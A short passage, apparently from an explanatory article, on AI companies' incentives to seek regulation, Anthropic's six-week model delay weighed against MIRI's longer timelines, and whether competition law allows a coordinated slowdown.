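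Both companies would benefit if a law slowed their competitors too, and critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect its position. The danger could still be real, and a company that delays a model gives something up. But six weeks is very short compared with the decades that MIRI's researchers have in mind, and Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing during the delay. At the threefold rate, six weeks of improvement in methods would cut the computation needed for a given ability by about 12%.

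The companies may also be unable to agree on a longer pause by themselves, because competitors that jointly restrict what they produce can break competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal.
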